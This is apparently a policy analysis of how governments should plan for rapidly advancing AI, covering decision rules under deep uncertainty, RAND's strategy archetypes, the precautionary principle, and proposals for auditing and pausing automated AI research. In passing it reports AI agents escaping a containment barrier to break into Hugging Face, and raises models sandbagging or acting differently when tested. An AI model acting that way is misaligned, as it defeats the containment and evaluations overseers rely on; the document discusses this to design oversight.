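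A country that adopts AI slowly could still face a preventive attack if a rival wrongly expects it to put AI to military use within months.

A country can also become dominant gradually. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead in AGI that grows because a country deploys its AI and reinvests the gains. Suppose two economies start at the same size, but one adopts AI well and grows by 20 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent. After ten years, the first is about 4.6 times as large, but no single year contained an obvious break, so a defence ministry that watches only for sudden shocks could miss the change. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers how a country might become dominant through this kind of growth without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

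The risk is greatest for countries that do not lead in AI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, the American analyst Adam Segal writes that the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. That hope depends on the diffusion argument. Segal warns that if AI can rapidly improve itself and still needs enormous capital and computing power, these countries may never catch up.

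Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months at the AI frontier, and that such a lead would be "enormously advantageous" by 2028. The company has a commercial interest in controls that hold back its Chinese competitors. Still, a lead of a given length does become more valuable as progress speeds up. If AI improves at twice its former rate, a 12-month lead equals two years of progress at the old rate. Armed forces that need three years to adopt a model could waste most of that lead, but a company that uses the model for its own research could benefit within days.

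### Could the security framing do harm?

Some critics consider it dangerous to treat AI as a national security race. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race with China has become an excuse to loosen safety standards. Those standards date from a real arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped develop them. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk people accept in everyday life, and a far lower target for designers. He also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and leave others to decide which are acceptable.

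Engineers turn such limits into requirements for particular machines. The four standard levels for safety systems range from at most one failure in every ten times the system is needed to at most one in 10,000. The developer then writes a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting.

Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of borrowing these terms and emptying them of meaning. A company may promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining catastrophe or giving a probability. General tests do not solve the problem, because a model that solves puzzles well may still be unfit to help choose targets. Aviation authorities, by comparison, certify a particular design of aircraft against rules for aircraft. Commercial models also bring security weaknesses into military systems, because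 an enemy may be able to tamper with their training data or software. The US Navy's chief information officer has advised against using such models in operations. Hasty adoption could therefore weaken the United States against China, the opposite of what its supporters want.

The race can also become an official assumption that nobody has to defend. In January 2026, the Pentagon ordered the US military to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Singh's *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (2026) observes that the order mentions "the AI arms race" in passing, in a section on system architecture, as if it were settled fact. Singh argues that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning, so the figures on the race come from people who profit from them.

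Secrecy makes both problems harder to correct. A company can keep a model's details confidential for commercial reasons, and an army can classify how it uses the model. Independent researchers may then be unable to check either the model or its effects.

This criticism is persuasive about AI that armed forces use for a defined job, such as analysing drone footage. Rivalry with China does not make an unreliable system more reliable, and officials who relax a standard should have to say how many extra failures they expect. The criticism is less persuasive as a reason to dismiss the dangers of highly capable AI. Khlaaf and West called many claims about AI's capabilities and intentions speculative, but they wrote before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and AI companies found weaknesses in working cryptography. They also separate safety, which concerns harmful effects, from research into whether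 an AI pursues the goals its developers intended, but the agents at Hugging Face caused harm because they pursued a goal that nobody had intended.

Traditional standards also require test results that predict how a system will behave in use. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, engineers need about 30,000 tests in a row without a failure. Even that many successes would prove little if an AI system behaved differently when it recognised a test, or if an enemy chose the conditions in which it had to work.

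Treating AI as a security issue doesn't always speed up its development. Anthropic and Google reportedly paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request. That case supports the complaint about secrecy more than the one about racing, since outsiders can't judge whether the pause was wise.

### Telling a sudden break from gradual change

Pruet and colleagues consider three possible outcomes as developers put more resources into AI. Capabilities may improve gently, capabilities may jump, or AI may become "spiky", with extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas. A trailing country has more reason to attack early if it expects a jump. The cryptographic discoveries look like an example of spiky AI, since the same models could not yet replace whole armies or research institutes.

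AI that improves smoothly on tests can still have sudden effects. Pruet and colleagues use military planning as an example. Suppose an army can choose a shorter supply route that depends on a bridge, and the enemy can exploit that dependence only at the seventh step of a campaign. An AI that plans five steps ahead recommends the shorter route, while one that plans eight steps ahead detects the trap. Improving from five steps to six changes nothing, but improving from six to seven lets one side set traps that the other cannot see. A planner who looked only at the average rise in planning ability would miss this threshold.

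The table lists things a government could observe that bear on the uncertainties Pruet and colleagues raise about thresholds, resources and diffusion. The interpretations are ours.

| What to observe | Points to gradual change | Points to a sudden break |
|---|---|---|
| Results on hard military and scientific problems as computing power grows | Each increase brings a modest gain | Long-standing failures suddenly become successes |
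| Gains across different subjects | Progress in one subject rarely carries over to others | Many subjects cross important thresholds together |
| Discoveries by a country with ten times a rival's computing power | Slightly more than the rival makes | Discoveries the rival cannot match or counter |
| Time for rivals to match a leading model | Short and stable | Growing longer |
| Time from a discovery to a working prototype | About the same as before | Falling quickly in several fields |

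These signs can conflict. Pruet and colleagues report that leading models have tended to improve in mathematics, coding and writing at the same time, so the first developer to cross one threshold may cross many. They also report that many groups are close behind the leaders, which makes lasting dominance less likely. But rapid copying would give more groups a dangerous capability, so a government should not assume that a short lag means safety.

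Pruet and colleagues propose two measures that governments could track. National Inference Compute would measure how much useful output of a given quality a country's AI can produce continuously. Compute Mobilization Latency would measure how long a government needs, after deciding to act, to redirect computing power to a national purpose. A country with ten million chips spread among private companies might need six months to redirect them, while a rival with three million might need two weeks. In a short crisis, the rival would have more usable computing power. OpenAI would probably benefit if governments saw computing power as a source of national strength, but that does not make the measures less useful.

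Neither measure would show how much AI speeds up military science, which Pruet and colleagues consider one of the most important unknowns. In February 2026 they found very few measurements of this effect and no sound way to project them forward, so they called for large studies of how the best models affect research. These studies would also test the diffusion argument directly if researchers counted discoveries and recorded how long each took to reach its first practical use.

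Expensive preparations look premature while experts disagree, and Pruet and colleagues fear that this has produced "a period of false stability". They think most of the argument is now about whether much more capable AI will arrive in two years or in ten. Both are short compared with the time security institutions take to change, so a reform that needs fifteen years would come too late either way.

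## How should a government choose when it cannot assign probabilities?

Officials who begin a reform now are acting before experts agree on when much more capable AI will arrive. Most planning tools, including the security risk formula, require probabilities. A government without agreed probabilities can still compare its options, but its choice may depend on the rule it uses to compare them.

### What makes uncertainty deep

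An insurer can estimate from past records how many houses will burn down next year, even though it doesn't know which ones. A government planning for superintelligence has no such records. Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or the value of the outcomes. Uncertain Futures, an online guide to decision methods, also applies the term when decision-makers do not know these things.

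All three kinds of disagreement arise with AI. On probabilities, Segal writes that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if the trends many company leaders rely on continue, but that other researchers are more sceptical. People disagree about the model because nobody knows whether better software can sustain an intelligence explosion without more chips. Two officials who agree on every forecast may still disagree about how much extra risk of losing control of AI is worth accepting to stay ahead of China.

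Britain also faces this problem. RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a study for the British government, lists deep uncertainty about AI's effects among its most important findings. It still offers a first ranking of priorities for officials to revise as the evidence improves.

Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that methods based on prediction can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions under these conditions. For example, if a minister justifies better security at data centres by forecasting superintelligence in 2028, opponents can attack the forecast without addressing the security itself. If superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2028, the programme may lose its funding even though it was protecting the data centres from ordinary theft.

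### Three options and two futures

An invented example shows how the rules differ. A government can race to build more capable AI, restrain its development, or hedge by continuing at a moderate pace while paying for defences. It does not know whether AI will become extremely dangerous soon ("near") or only much later ("far"). Losses are in arbitrary units. An option's regret is its loss minus the loss from the best option in the same future.

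| Option | Loss if danger is near | Loss if danger is far | Regret if near | Regret if far | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Restrain | 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Hedge | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

The expected value rule weights each loss by its probability and picks the option with the lowest average. If *p* is the chance that danger is near, the averages are:

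Race: 100*p*

Restrain: 10*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 − 30*p*

Hedge: 30*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 20*p*

Hedging beats racing when *p* is above 12.5 per cent and beats restraint when *p* is below 60 per cent. Officials who put *p* at 15 and 55 per cent can therefore both support hedging without resolving their disagreement. An official who puts *p* at 5 per cent will want to race, and one who puts it at 70 per cent will want restraint.

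The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the hedge, whose largest regret is 20. The rule needs no probabilities, but the drawback is that it ignores them even when there is good evidence for them. If everyone agreed that the chance of near danger was 1 per cent, racing would have an average loss of 1 and hedging an average loss of 10.2, but minimax regret would still pick the hedge.

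Both rules depend on estimated losses. Here the loss from restraint is 40 if danger is far, mainly because a rival might get ahead. An official who agrees with CSIS that Chinese dominance in AI would not threaten American survival might reduce the 40 to 15. The largest regret from restraint would then be 15, so minimax regret would favour restraint over the hedge. Under expected value, the hedge would be the best option only when *p* was between 12.5 and 20 per cent. Officials who seem to disagree about the odds of dangerous AI may therefore disagree about how much harm a rival could do.

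### If the loss is permanent

In the example, racing while danger is near costs 100, only ten times the cost of restraint. A loss of control that ended human government would be far worse, and nobody could make up for it later. If the loss from racing is *L*, hedging beats racing on average when:

*p* > 10 ÷ (*L* − 20)

The threshold is 12.5 per cent when *L* is 100, about 1 per cent when *L* is 1,000 and about 0.1 per cent when *L* is 10,000. At the two higher values, a supporter of racing would have to show that near danger was almost impossible, which nobody has the evidence to do.

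Permanent losses also matter more when a government takes the same gamble repeatedly, so a risk that looks tolerable for one year may be poor policy over a generation. A country that accepts a 5 per cent chance of ruin each year has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten years and an 8 per cent chance of surviving fifty.

The case for hedging is weaker than these thresholds suggest, because hedging may not prevent the catastrophe. Suppose that if danger is near, hedging still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a loss of 1,000. Its average loss in that future is then 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 1,000, or 78.5. This raises hedging's largest regret to 68.5, so restraint, whose largest regret is 40, is now the better choice under minimax regret. Under expected value, restraint is better once *p* exceeds about 30 per cent.

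But restraint by one country may not prevent the catastrophe either, since a rival could cause it. If restraint also leaves a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000, its average loss in the dangerous future is 59.5, and the hedge is again the minimax-regret choice. The decision therefore depends on how much a country lowers the risk to everyone by holding back its own AI. Restraint is very valuable if rivals would hold back too, but it may achieve little if they would carry on at the same speed.

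If a government treats catastrophe as an infinite loss, it cannot rank its options by average loss, because every option leaves some chance of catastrophe and so has an infinite average loss.

### Testing a plan against many futures

A robust strategy performs acceptably across many possible futures, even if it is best in none. Robust decision-making, a method for finding such strategies, grew partly out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s about computer simulations of war. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Britain sent a fleet, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the outcome. The modellers declined, saying their simulations gave insight rather than predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

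*Shaping the next one hundred years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) set out new methods for long-term policy analysis, and *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explained robust decision-making to policymakers. A conventional analyst first asks everyone to agree on the likely future and then looks for the best plan. In robust decision-making, the analyst starts with a plan and runs a model thousands of times under different assumptions to find the conditions in which the plan fails. Officials then change the plan, or decide in advance which warning signs will make them switch to another one.

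Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a government plans to keep the most capable models in a few guarded data centres. A stress test might show that the plan works well unless rivals can match a new model in less than six months. Officials would then track how long rivals take to catch up. If that time fell to nine months, they would begin moving money from guarding the models to defending the networks that copied models could attack. They could do this without anyone agreeing beforehand on how likely rapid copying was.

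The government in the earlier example could set a limit on the loss it will accept. With a limit of 35, only the hedge stays within it in both futures. With a limit of 20, no option does, so planners have to devise a better one. This is an advantage over rules that choose from a fixed list.

Another version of robustness gives up a little average performance for much better results in the worst cases. *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) examines this trade-off for climate policy. At a 10 per cent chance of near danger, the average loss is 10 from racing and 12 from hedging, but hedging reduces the worst loss from 100 to 30.

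Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared several decision rules using a simulated lake. A community benefits from polluting the lake, but past some unknown level the pollution causes a change that may be irreversible. They tested expected value, precaution and three kinds of robustness: giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, performing acceptably in many futures, and keeping options open. The three kinds of robustness led to similar strategies. Robust strategies could be better than the supposedly optimal one when the uncertainty was deep enough and the available policies were varied enough.

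Like AI, the lake has a dangerous threshold that nobody can locate beforehand. Unlike the lake, though, an AI system might try to outwit the people managing it, and a rival state might gain by developing it first.

Critics can also object that robustness tests still rely on probabilities implicitly. Suppose an analyst tests a plan against 100 futures, 90 of them with slow AI progress, and the plan fails whenever progress is fast. It succeeds in 90 per cent of the futures. If the analyst adds 90 more futures with fast progress, it succeeds in less than half, though nothing in the world has changed. To decide which set is fairer, the analyst has to judge which futures are more plausible. The analyst can partly address this by using several sets of probabilities and reporting where the best choice changes, as with the thresholds of 12.5 and 60 per cent.

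### RAND's seven strategies

RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* (September 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to American policy. Its seven archetypal strategies, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), fall into three families.

The coexistence family assumes that people can live alongside very capable AI. Under Dominance, the United States leads and suppresses other countries' programmes. Under Co-Development, it leads a group that includes China and builds safe superintelligence jointly, with shared computing power and inspections. Preparedness relies on looser coordination, such as voluntary commitments and independent testing, and on a society able to absorb and recover from AI accidents.

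Denial strategies are meant to prevent dangerous AI or help people survive it. A Moratorium would verifiably halt AI development worldwide above set thresholds. Under the strategy RAND calls Deterrence, the United States would stop its own most advanced development and use all its power to prevent foreign programmes, destroying them if necessary. Unlike MAIM, this strategy would require the United States to give up the race. Continuity of Society is the last resort, in which some people would survive in scattered, self-sufficient settlements hardened against AI.

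Acceleration is a separate family of strategies. Its supporters think that holding AI back is more dangerous than building it, and they expect markets, competition and rapid trial and error to make AI safe as it is developed.

The best choice depends on five uncertainties.

| Uncertainty | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous to justify its benefits? | Buy time, build defences and invest in resilience | The case for acceleration is stronger |
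| Can people and advanced AI coexist in a stable way? | Build and deploy advanced AI | Restrain or suppress AI, or protect people from it |
| Can countries cooperate to restrain AI? | Cooperative strategies become available | Restraint requires coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive advantage? | Acting alone may make sense if the United States can keep the lead | No country can dictate terms to the rest |
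| Can technology controls suppress AI programmes? | Deterrence becomes possible | Others can continue without fear of being stopped |

Five yes-or-no questions give 32 combinations, and changing a single answer can reverse the advice. Suppose danger is near and coexistence is impossible. If countries can cooperate, the obvious choice is a Moratorium. If they can't, but controls on technology work, the choice becomes Deterrence, and the United States threatens China's data centres instead of negotiating with China. If controls don't work either, almost the only option left is Continuity of Society.

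RAND recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy because nobody can answer these questions yet. The United States would spend money now on work such as safety research and ways to verify agreements, so that it could still choose among the strategies later. RAND's stated aims are to secure American advantage and to ensure that humanity survives and keeps control of its future.

An earlier RAND paper, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025), compared six archetypal strategies and ended with a less ambitious recommendation of several "no-regret" steps. Because these steps suit any strategy, they need less justification than an expensive option that a government may never use.

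*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares how well cooperative development, a bid for strategic advantage, and a global moratorium suit different futures. It favours cooperation when there is plenty of time and AI is fairly easy to align. Aligning AI means making it pursue the goals its developers intend. A bid for advantage becomes more viable when time is short or alignment is moderately difficult, especially if countries are unlikely to cooperate.

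That seems to conflict with RAND's advice to buy time when danger is near, but the two address different dangers. If advanced AI is close and easy to control, the main threat is a rival who gets it first, so moving faster helps. Moving faster makes matters worse if the AI is hard to control. A government that knows only that advanced AI is coming soon therefore can't yet tell whether to hurry.

### What flexibility costs

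Clark emphasises that keeping options open costs money. This spending is hard to defend in a budget hearing, because an option can be successful even if nobody ever uses it. Clark thinks current American policy is closest to Acceleration and neglects safety measures the country would need if progress continued.

Its value depends on learning something in time to act on it. In the earlier example, suppose the chance of near danger is 30 per cent. The hedge then has an average loss of 16. A government that could find out for certain whether danger was near or far would restrain if it was near and race if it was far, for an average loss of 0.3 × 10, or 3. It should therefore accept up to 13 in other losses to be able to learn the answer and change course.

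Now suppose the government races while it waits and pays 5 for the ability to stop. If danger is near, there is a chance *q* that it arrives before the government notices. Stopping in time costs 10 and stopping too late costs 100, so the average loss is:

5 + 0.3 × (100*q* + 10(1 − *q*)) = 8 + 27*q*

This is lower than the hedge's 16 only if *q* is below about 30 per cent. If stopping too late is scored as 1,000, *q* must be below about 2.7 per cent. Racing with a brake is therefore a bad plan if AI improves faster than a government can detect danger and respond.

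Some of RAND's strategies also interfere with one another. If the United States prepares to destroy foreign AI programmes, China may refuse to develop AI with it. If the United States races to keep Dominance available, it may run out of time to negotiate a Moratorium. A long halt could erase the lead that Dominance requires. No government can keep all seven options equally open, so it has to decide which ones it can do without.

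Some choices have to come early because waiting for better evidence closes an option. A treaty on AI computing would need inspection equipment and trained inspectors, so governments have to start building the equipment and training people long before they know whether they will sign. Legal limits on who can command an automated army are easiest to pass before anyone has one.

Waiting preserves more options, however, when a government is deciding whether to permit publication of a powerful model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It can forbid publication today and permit it next year, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Waiting loses this advantage if rivals publish equivalent models in the meantime.

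Flexibility can also become an excuse for delay. Like a rival under MAIM, a government watching its own companies automate their research has no obvious moment to act. Every month it can decide that the evidence is not quite strong enough and wait for more. A strategy that preserves options therefore needs a date or a measured threshold at which officials must either act or explain publicly why they haven't.

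Having only extreme options is also dangerous. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of America's most capable AI models were offline worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. Rasser wants Washington to have intermediate options. A leader who can only shut a model down or leave it running may wait too long, because a shutdown harms every legitimate user.

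### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan, the US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government, offer a simpler way to sort the possibilities. Their *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sorts them by whether AI will accelerate to superintelligence or level off with uneven abilities, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing to the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

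They think the United States might need something like the Manhattan Project if superintelligence is achievable, copying is hard and China is racing. The country would then tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them and guard its models closely. If AI instead levels off and copying is easy while China is still racing, secrecy achieves little, and the better policy may be to license or publish safe versions of important systems so that other countries build on American technology.

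Sullivan and Feldman want officials to use the world they think most likely as a base case, then hedge against the worst worlds even if those are less likely. For each policy, officials would ask whether it works in several worlds, whether they could reverse it, and how much damage it would do if the base case were wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that a different world was emerging and update the odds.

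A government that starts from a base case is again judging probabilities, but only roughly. This is useful because a ministry that prepares equally for every scenario may spend too little on the likely ones. But the base case may become the official forecast, and officials who have built programmes around it then have a reason to dismiss signs that they were wrong.

The two frameworks also treat different questions as open. RAND asks whether people can coexist with advanced AI at all. Sullivan and Feldman treat loss of control as a risk to manage within several of their worlds. If superintelligence comes within reach, they suggest adding a question about whether it would be beneficial or dangerous, but by then it may be late to start planning for dangerous superintelligence. Their question about China's intentions, however, makes explicit an assumption behind much American policy.

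Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that American choices affect which world emerges. They expect that China would probably start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence first. The loss table leaves out this effect because it gives near danger the same probability whatever the government does. If that probability is 10 per cent, racing has an average loss of 10, which is lower than the hedge's 12. But if racing provokes rivals and raises the probability to 20 per cent, its average loss doubles to 20 and the hedge is better.

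### Limits before trade-offs

All these rules can let a government trade a small chance of global disaster for some national advantage, if the advantage is large enough. Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, argues that leaders should not weigh the two on a single scale. The paper draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. Agent-neutral reasons apply to everyone. For example, anyone has a reason to reduce suffering because suffering is bad. Agent-relative reasons depend on who somebody is, such as a US president's particular duty to protect Americans. Nagel held that both kinds are legitimate and that reasoning cannot remove the tension between them.

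National leaders face this tension over AI because they have a duty to protect their own citizens and also a duty to prevent grave harm to people anywhere. Cibralic proposes applying these duties in order. The risk of a catastrophic and irreversible outcome first limits which strategies are permissible, and leaders then weigh national interests only among those strategies.

The order matters because a purely national calculation leaves out most of the harm from a worldwide catastrophe. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so a US agency that counted only American lives would put the harm at about a twenty-fifth of its true size. It might then accept a strategy that it would reject if it counted everyone.

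Every option leaves some risk of catastrophe, so a government would still need to decide how much is too much. If it sets no numerical limit, opponents can call any strategy impermissible, and even if it sets one, they can dispute whether a strategy exceeds it. A supporter of racing could also argue that permanent rule by a foreign dictatorship would be an irreversible catastrophe for everyone, in which case the limit might rule out restraint instead of racing. Leaders who accept Cibralic's argument know which kind of risk to put first, but they still have to judge which strategy carries more of it.

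Applying a limit first can also change the choice among the remaining options. Suppose hedging leads to a loss of 45 when danger is near, not 30. If racing is an option, the largest regret is 35 for the hedge and 40 for restraint, so the hedge is the minimax-regret choice. If the government rules out racing as impermissible, regret is no longer measured against racing. The largest regret from restraint falls to 30 while the hedge's stays at 35, so restraint becomes the minimax-regret choice. Officials who use minimax regret should therefore settle what is permissible before they calculate, and check whether the result depends on an option they would never choose.

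### When precaution points to war

Cibralic's limit resembles the precautionary principle, which governments developed mainly for health and the environment. Under the basic form of the principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act against serious or irreversible harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment applied this only to cost-effective measures. Stronger versions shift the burden of proof to people who want to do something risky, who must first show that it is safe. Applied to the loss table, these versions rule out racing, because nobody can show that danger is far.

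Critics object that the precautionary principle can justify almost anything, and their best example is the Iraq War. Stern and Wiener (2006) argue in *Precaution Against Terrorism* that the US National Security Strategy of September 2002 was the same principle under another name. It called for action against threats before they had fully formed, and said that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction". American officials also shifted the burden of proof by demanding that Saddam Hussein show that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of them.

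Stern and Wiener note that the right tended to favour precaution against terrorists and oppose it for pollution, while the left did the reverse. The logic of precaution was the same in both cases and had the same weakness. A policy that reduces the chance of missing a real danger usually increases the chance of acting against a false one, and it may also create new dangers.

The same precautionary reasoning could support an attack on a rival's AI programme. A government could argue that the rival might be close to superintelligence, that the harm would be irreversible, and that it can't wait for proof. But if the government applied the same precaution to nuclear war, it would rule out the attack, so the principle leads to opposite decisions depending on which danger a leader considers first.

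Stern and Wiener recommend comparing all the risks that a policy reduces with all those it increases. Suppose a rival's project has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, and an attack would cut that chance to 1 per cent. Considering only that danger, the attack reduces the expected loss by 40. But if the attack also has a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war with the same loss, it adds 100 to the expected loss, and the government should not attack.

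By that calculation, the attack would still look worthwhile if the chance of nuclear war were below 4 per cent, and under deep uncertainty somebody will always offer an estimate that low. The figures for the rival's project would be just as doubtful. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine that intelligence on a rival's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

Precaution would be fairer if the burden of proof fell on whoever wants to take the step that is harder to reverse. The principle would then no longer favour whichever side describes the more frightening future. A government can lift a pause in AI training after three months if the fear proves unfounded, although it will have lost some time, but it can't take back a missile strike. By this standard, a company that wants to build a system nobody may be able to switch off would have to show that the system is safe, and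 a general who wants to bomb a foreign data centre would have to show that the danger is real.

Stern and Wiener also wanted a White House office to review counterterrorism measures before the government adopted them, as an existing office did for health and environmental rules. They suggested equivalents in other governments or at the UN Security Council. Such a review could take too long in an AI crisis that lasted days. The office could instead examine likely responses, including sabotage and shutdowns, beforehand and publish as much of its reasoning as secrecy allowed. A president who wanted to attack would then have to explain what had changed since the review.

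## What would a revised national plan contain, and how much of it exists?

Rules for choosing under uncertainty help a government only if it has options. If AI research began to accelerate uncontrollably, ministers would need to detect this, slow it down, keep the country functioning through the shocks, and agree on limits with rivals. Chan and colleagues recommend building the tools for this in advance and activating them as evidence arrives, because they expect an intelligence explosion to move faster than ordinary policymaking.

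Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Some of the people who would be subject to the rules therefore helped write them. That probably makes the proposals more practical, but it is also a reason to look for gaps. The largest gap is that Chan and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for when a government should act.

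### Seeing the acceleration

Most of the useful warning signs are inside the companies, so Chan and colleagues want companies to report standard figures to the government and outside auditors. Some figures, such as how much chips, data and long training runs limit research, would help predict an explosion. Others, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI, would show that one had begun. The government would also learn how well people were keeping control: who decides whether to use a new model more widely inside the company, where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, and what has gone wrong.

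A company could report all this and still mislead. For example, it could lower the reported share of research that AI completes with only high-level supervision by having an engineer glance at each result and then counting the work as closely supervised. An auditor working near the engineer can find out how closely the work is really supervised. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, and point to two American regulators as models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks.

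METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a trial run for this idea, and one weakness was that Anthropic decided what METR could publish. If the law required auditors to report to the government, they could pass on findings they cannot publish. Staffing would still be difficult. Permanent teams of ten at five companies would require 50 people who can follow the most advanced AI research, and the companies they inspect could hire them away. Each auditor would also know secrets that foreign spies want.

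Chan and colleagues would reserve the strictest rules for companies whose AI is at the frontier of AI research ability, or above a set level of it. This limits the number of auditors but could miss a company that catches up quickly. In September 2026, they found that existing mandatory reporting rules either covered companies' internal use of AI poorly or did not specify which figures to report.

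### Slowing or stopping it

A speed limit would cap how much AI capability may rise in a given period. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions a monthly cap as one option, along with mandatory pauses at set capability levels and bans on certain methods of AI self-improvement.

In the earlier example with r = 2, the first doubling of capability takes six months, but later ones shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 20 months. If the law required at least three months between doublings, only five would fit into the same period. Capability would still rise 32-fold, but people would have at least three months to study each doubling before the next.

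The cap works only if everyone agrees on how to measure capability. Today's tests are already becoming less useful. A company could also leave its best methods out of the tested version, or a model might do worse on purpose if it recognised the test. Regulators would need a continuing supply of questions that the companies had never seen.

Requiring human approval is another way to limit speed. Mindermann, McGurk and colleagues (2025), who include researchers at Fudan and Tsinghua universities and the Shanghai AI Lab, examine a red line that international scientists proposed in 2024. Under it, no AI system could improve itself or another AI system without explicit human approval and assistance. Mindermann and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. If a company's AI agents proposed 5,000 changes a day and a proper review took ten minutes, the company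 would need about 100 full-time reviewers. It would have to slow its agents, hire more reviewers or let reviews become a formality, and competition would push it towards the last option.

Chan and colleagues want data centre operators and AI companies to work out with governments how to pause particular research jobs in an emergency without shutting down a whole data centre that also serves hospitals and banks. They also want some experiments to run on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to any other network. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face because a barrier meant to contain them failed, and an air gap is harder to cross than a software setting.

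Chan and colleagues warn that a badly written law giving a government the power to slow research could let it hold back every company except its favourite. A narrow power that applies the same published threshold to every company and expires unless renewed would be harder to abuse than a general right to intervene. Slowing research also delays medicines and other benefits.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the world lacks tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The government had taken two models offline in June, but withdrawing a product from customers is different from slowing a company's internal research.

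### One trigger, from signal to decision

Chan and colleagues set no thresholds, so the trigger below is invented. It goes off when a company's models have improved over the past three months at no less than three times their 2024–25 rate, and AI completes at least half of the company's research with only high-level supervision. On the latest figures, Anthropic had met neither condition. Its models were improving at 1.9 times their 2024–25 rate, and AI completed 26 per cent of its research with that little supervision.

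| Time | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Auditors inside the company | Find that both conditions hold and alert the government's AI testing body |
| Days 1–4 | A separate team at the testing body | Repeat the tests with unseen questions and check the company's logs |
| Day 5 | Head of the testing body | Confirms or dismisses the alarm |
| Day 6 | The company | Stops using its newest models for AI research for 30 days, but keeps serving customers |
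| By day 20 | A court | Hears any appeal |
| By day 36 | Head of government | Lifts, extends or tightens the pause, and publishes the reasons |

The pause starts automatically once the head of the testing body confirms the alarm. Ministers can end it early, but they do not have to make the hard decision to start it. This deals with the problem that there is never an obvious moment to act during a gradual acceleration.

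Both conditions are necessary because progress also sped up sharply in 2024, before AI did much of the work. A rule about pace alone could stop a company that had found a good new method. The law would also have to specify in advance how to calculate the figures, because different calculations give very different results and a company facing a pause would argue for the lowest.

The speed of the procedure matters a great deal. If the pace of progress doubles every two months, then by the time the three-month average reaches three times the old rate, the current pace is almost five times that rate. In the six days before the pause, the company makes about as much progress as it used to make in a month. If the government instead took six months to pass an emergency law, the company would make about eight years of progress at the old rate.

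Suppose a 30-day pause costs €6 billion in lost business and lost lead, whether or not the alarm is real. Suppose also that, if a real acceleration is under way, the pause lowers the chance of a €10 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €100 billion on average. The pause is then worth its price if more than 6 per cent of alarms are real. In the earlier discussion of strategic warning, about one in five of the imperfect alarm's warnings was real, which is well above that threshold.

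But if the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by only a tenth of a percentage point, at least 60 per cent of alarms would have to be real to justify it. The pause could be valuable if investigators arrive with tests ready and the authority to demand changes, but it would mostly cost money if they spend the 30 days arranging office space and security passes. Nobody can measure how much the pause would reduce the risk, so ministers would have to judge that from how well rehearsed the investigators were.

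False alarms also make people impatient, and after two or three the companies would press for a higher threshold and probably get it. An alarm could be missed because the tests were outdated or because a company had moved its most automated research to a subsidiary abroad. The auditors should therefore be able to raise an alarm on their own judgement even when the figures look normal, but the head of the testing body should then need stronger evidence to confirm it.

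### Finding dangers before an enemy does

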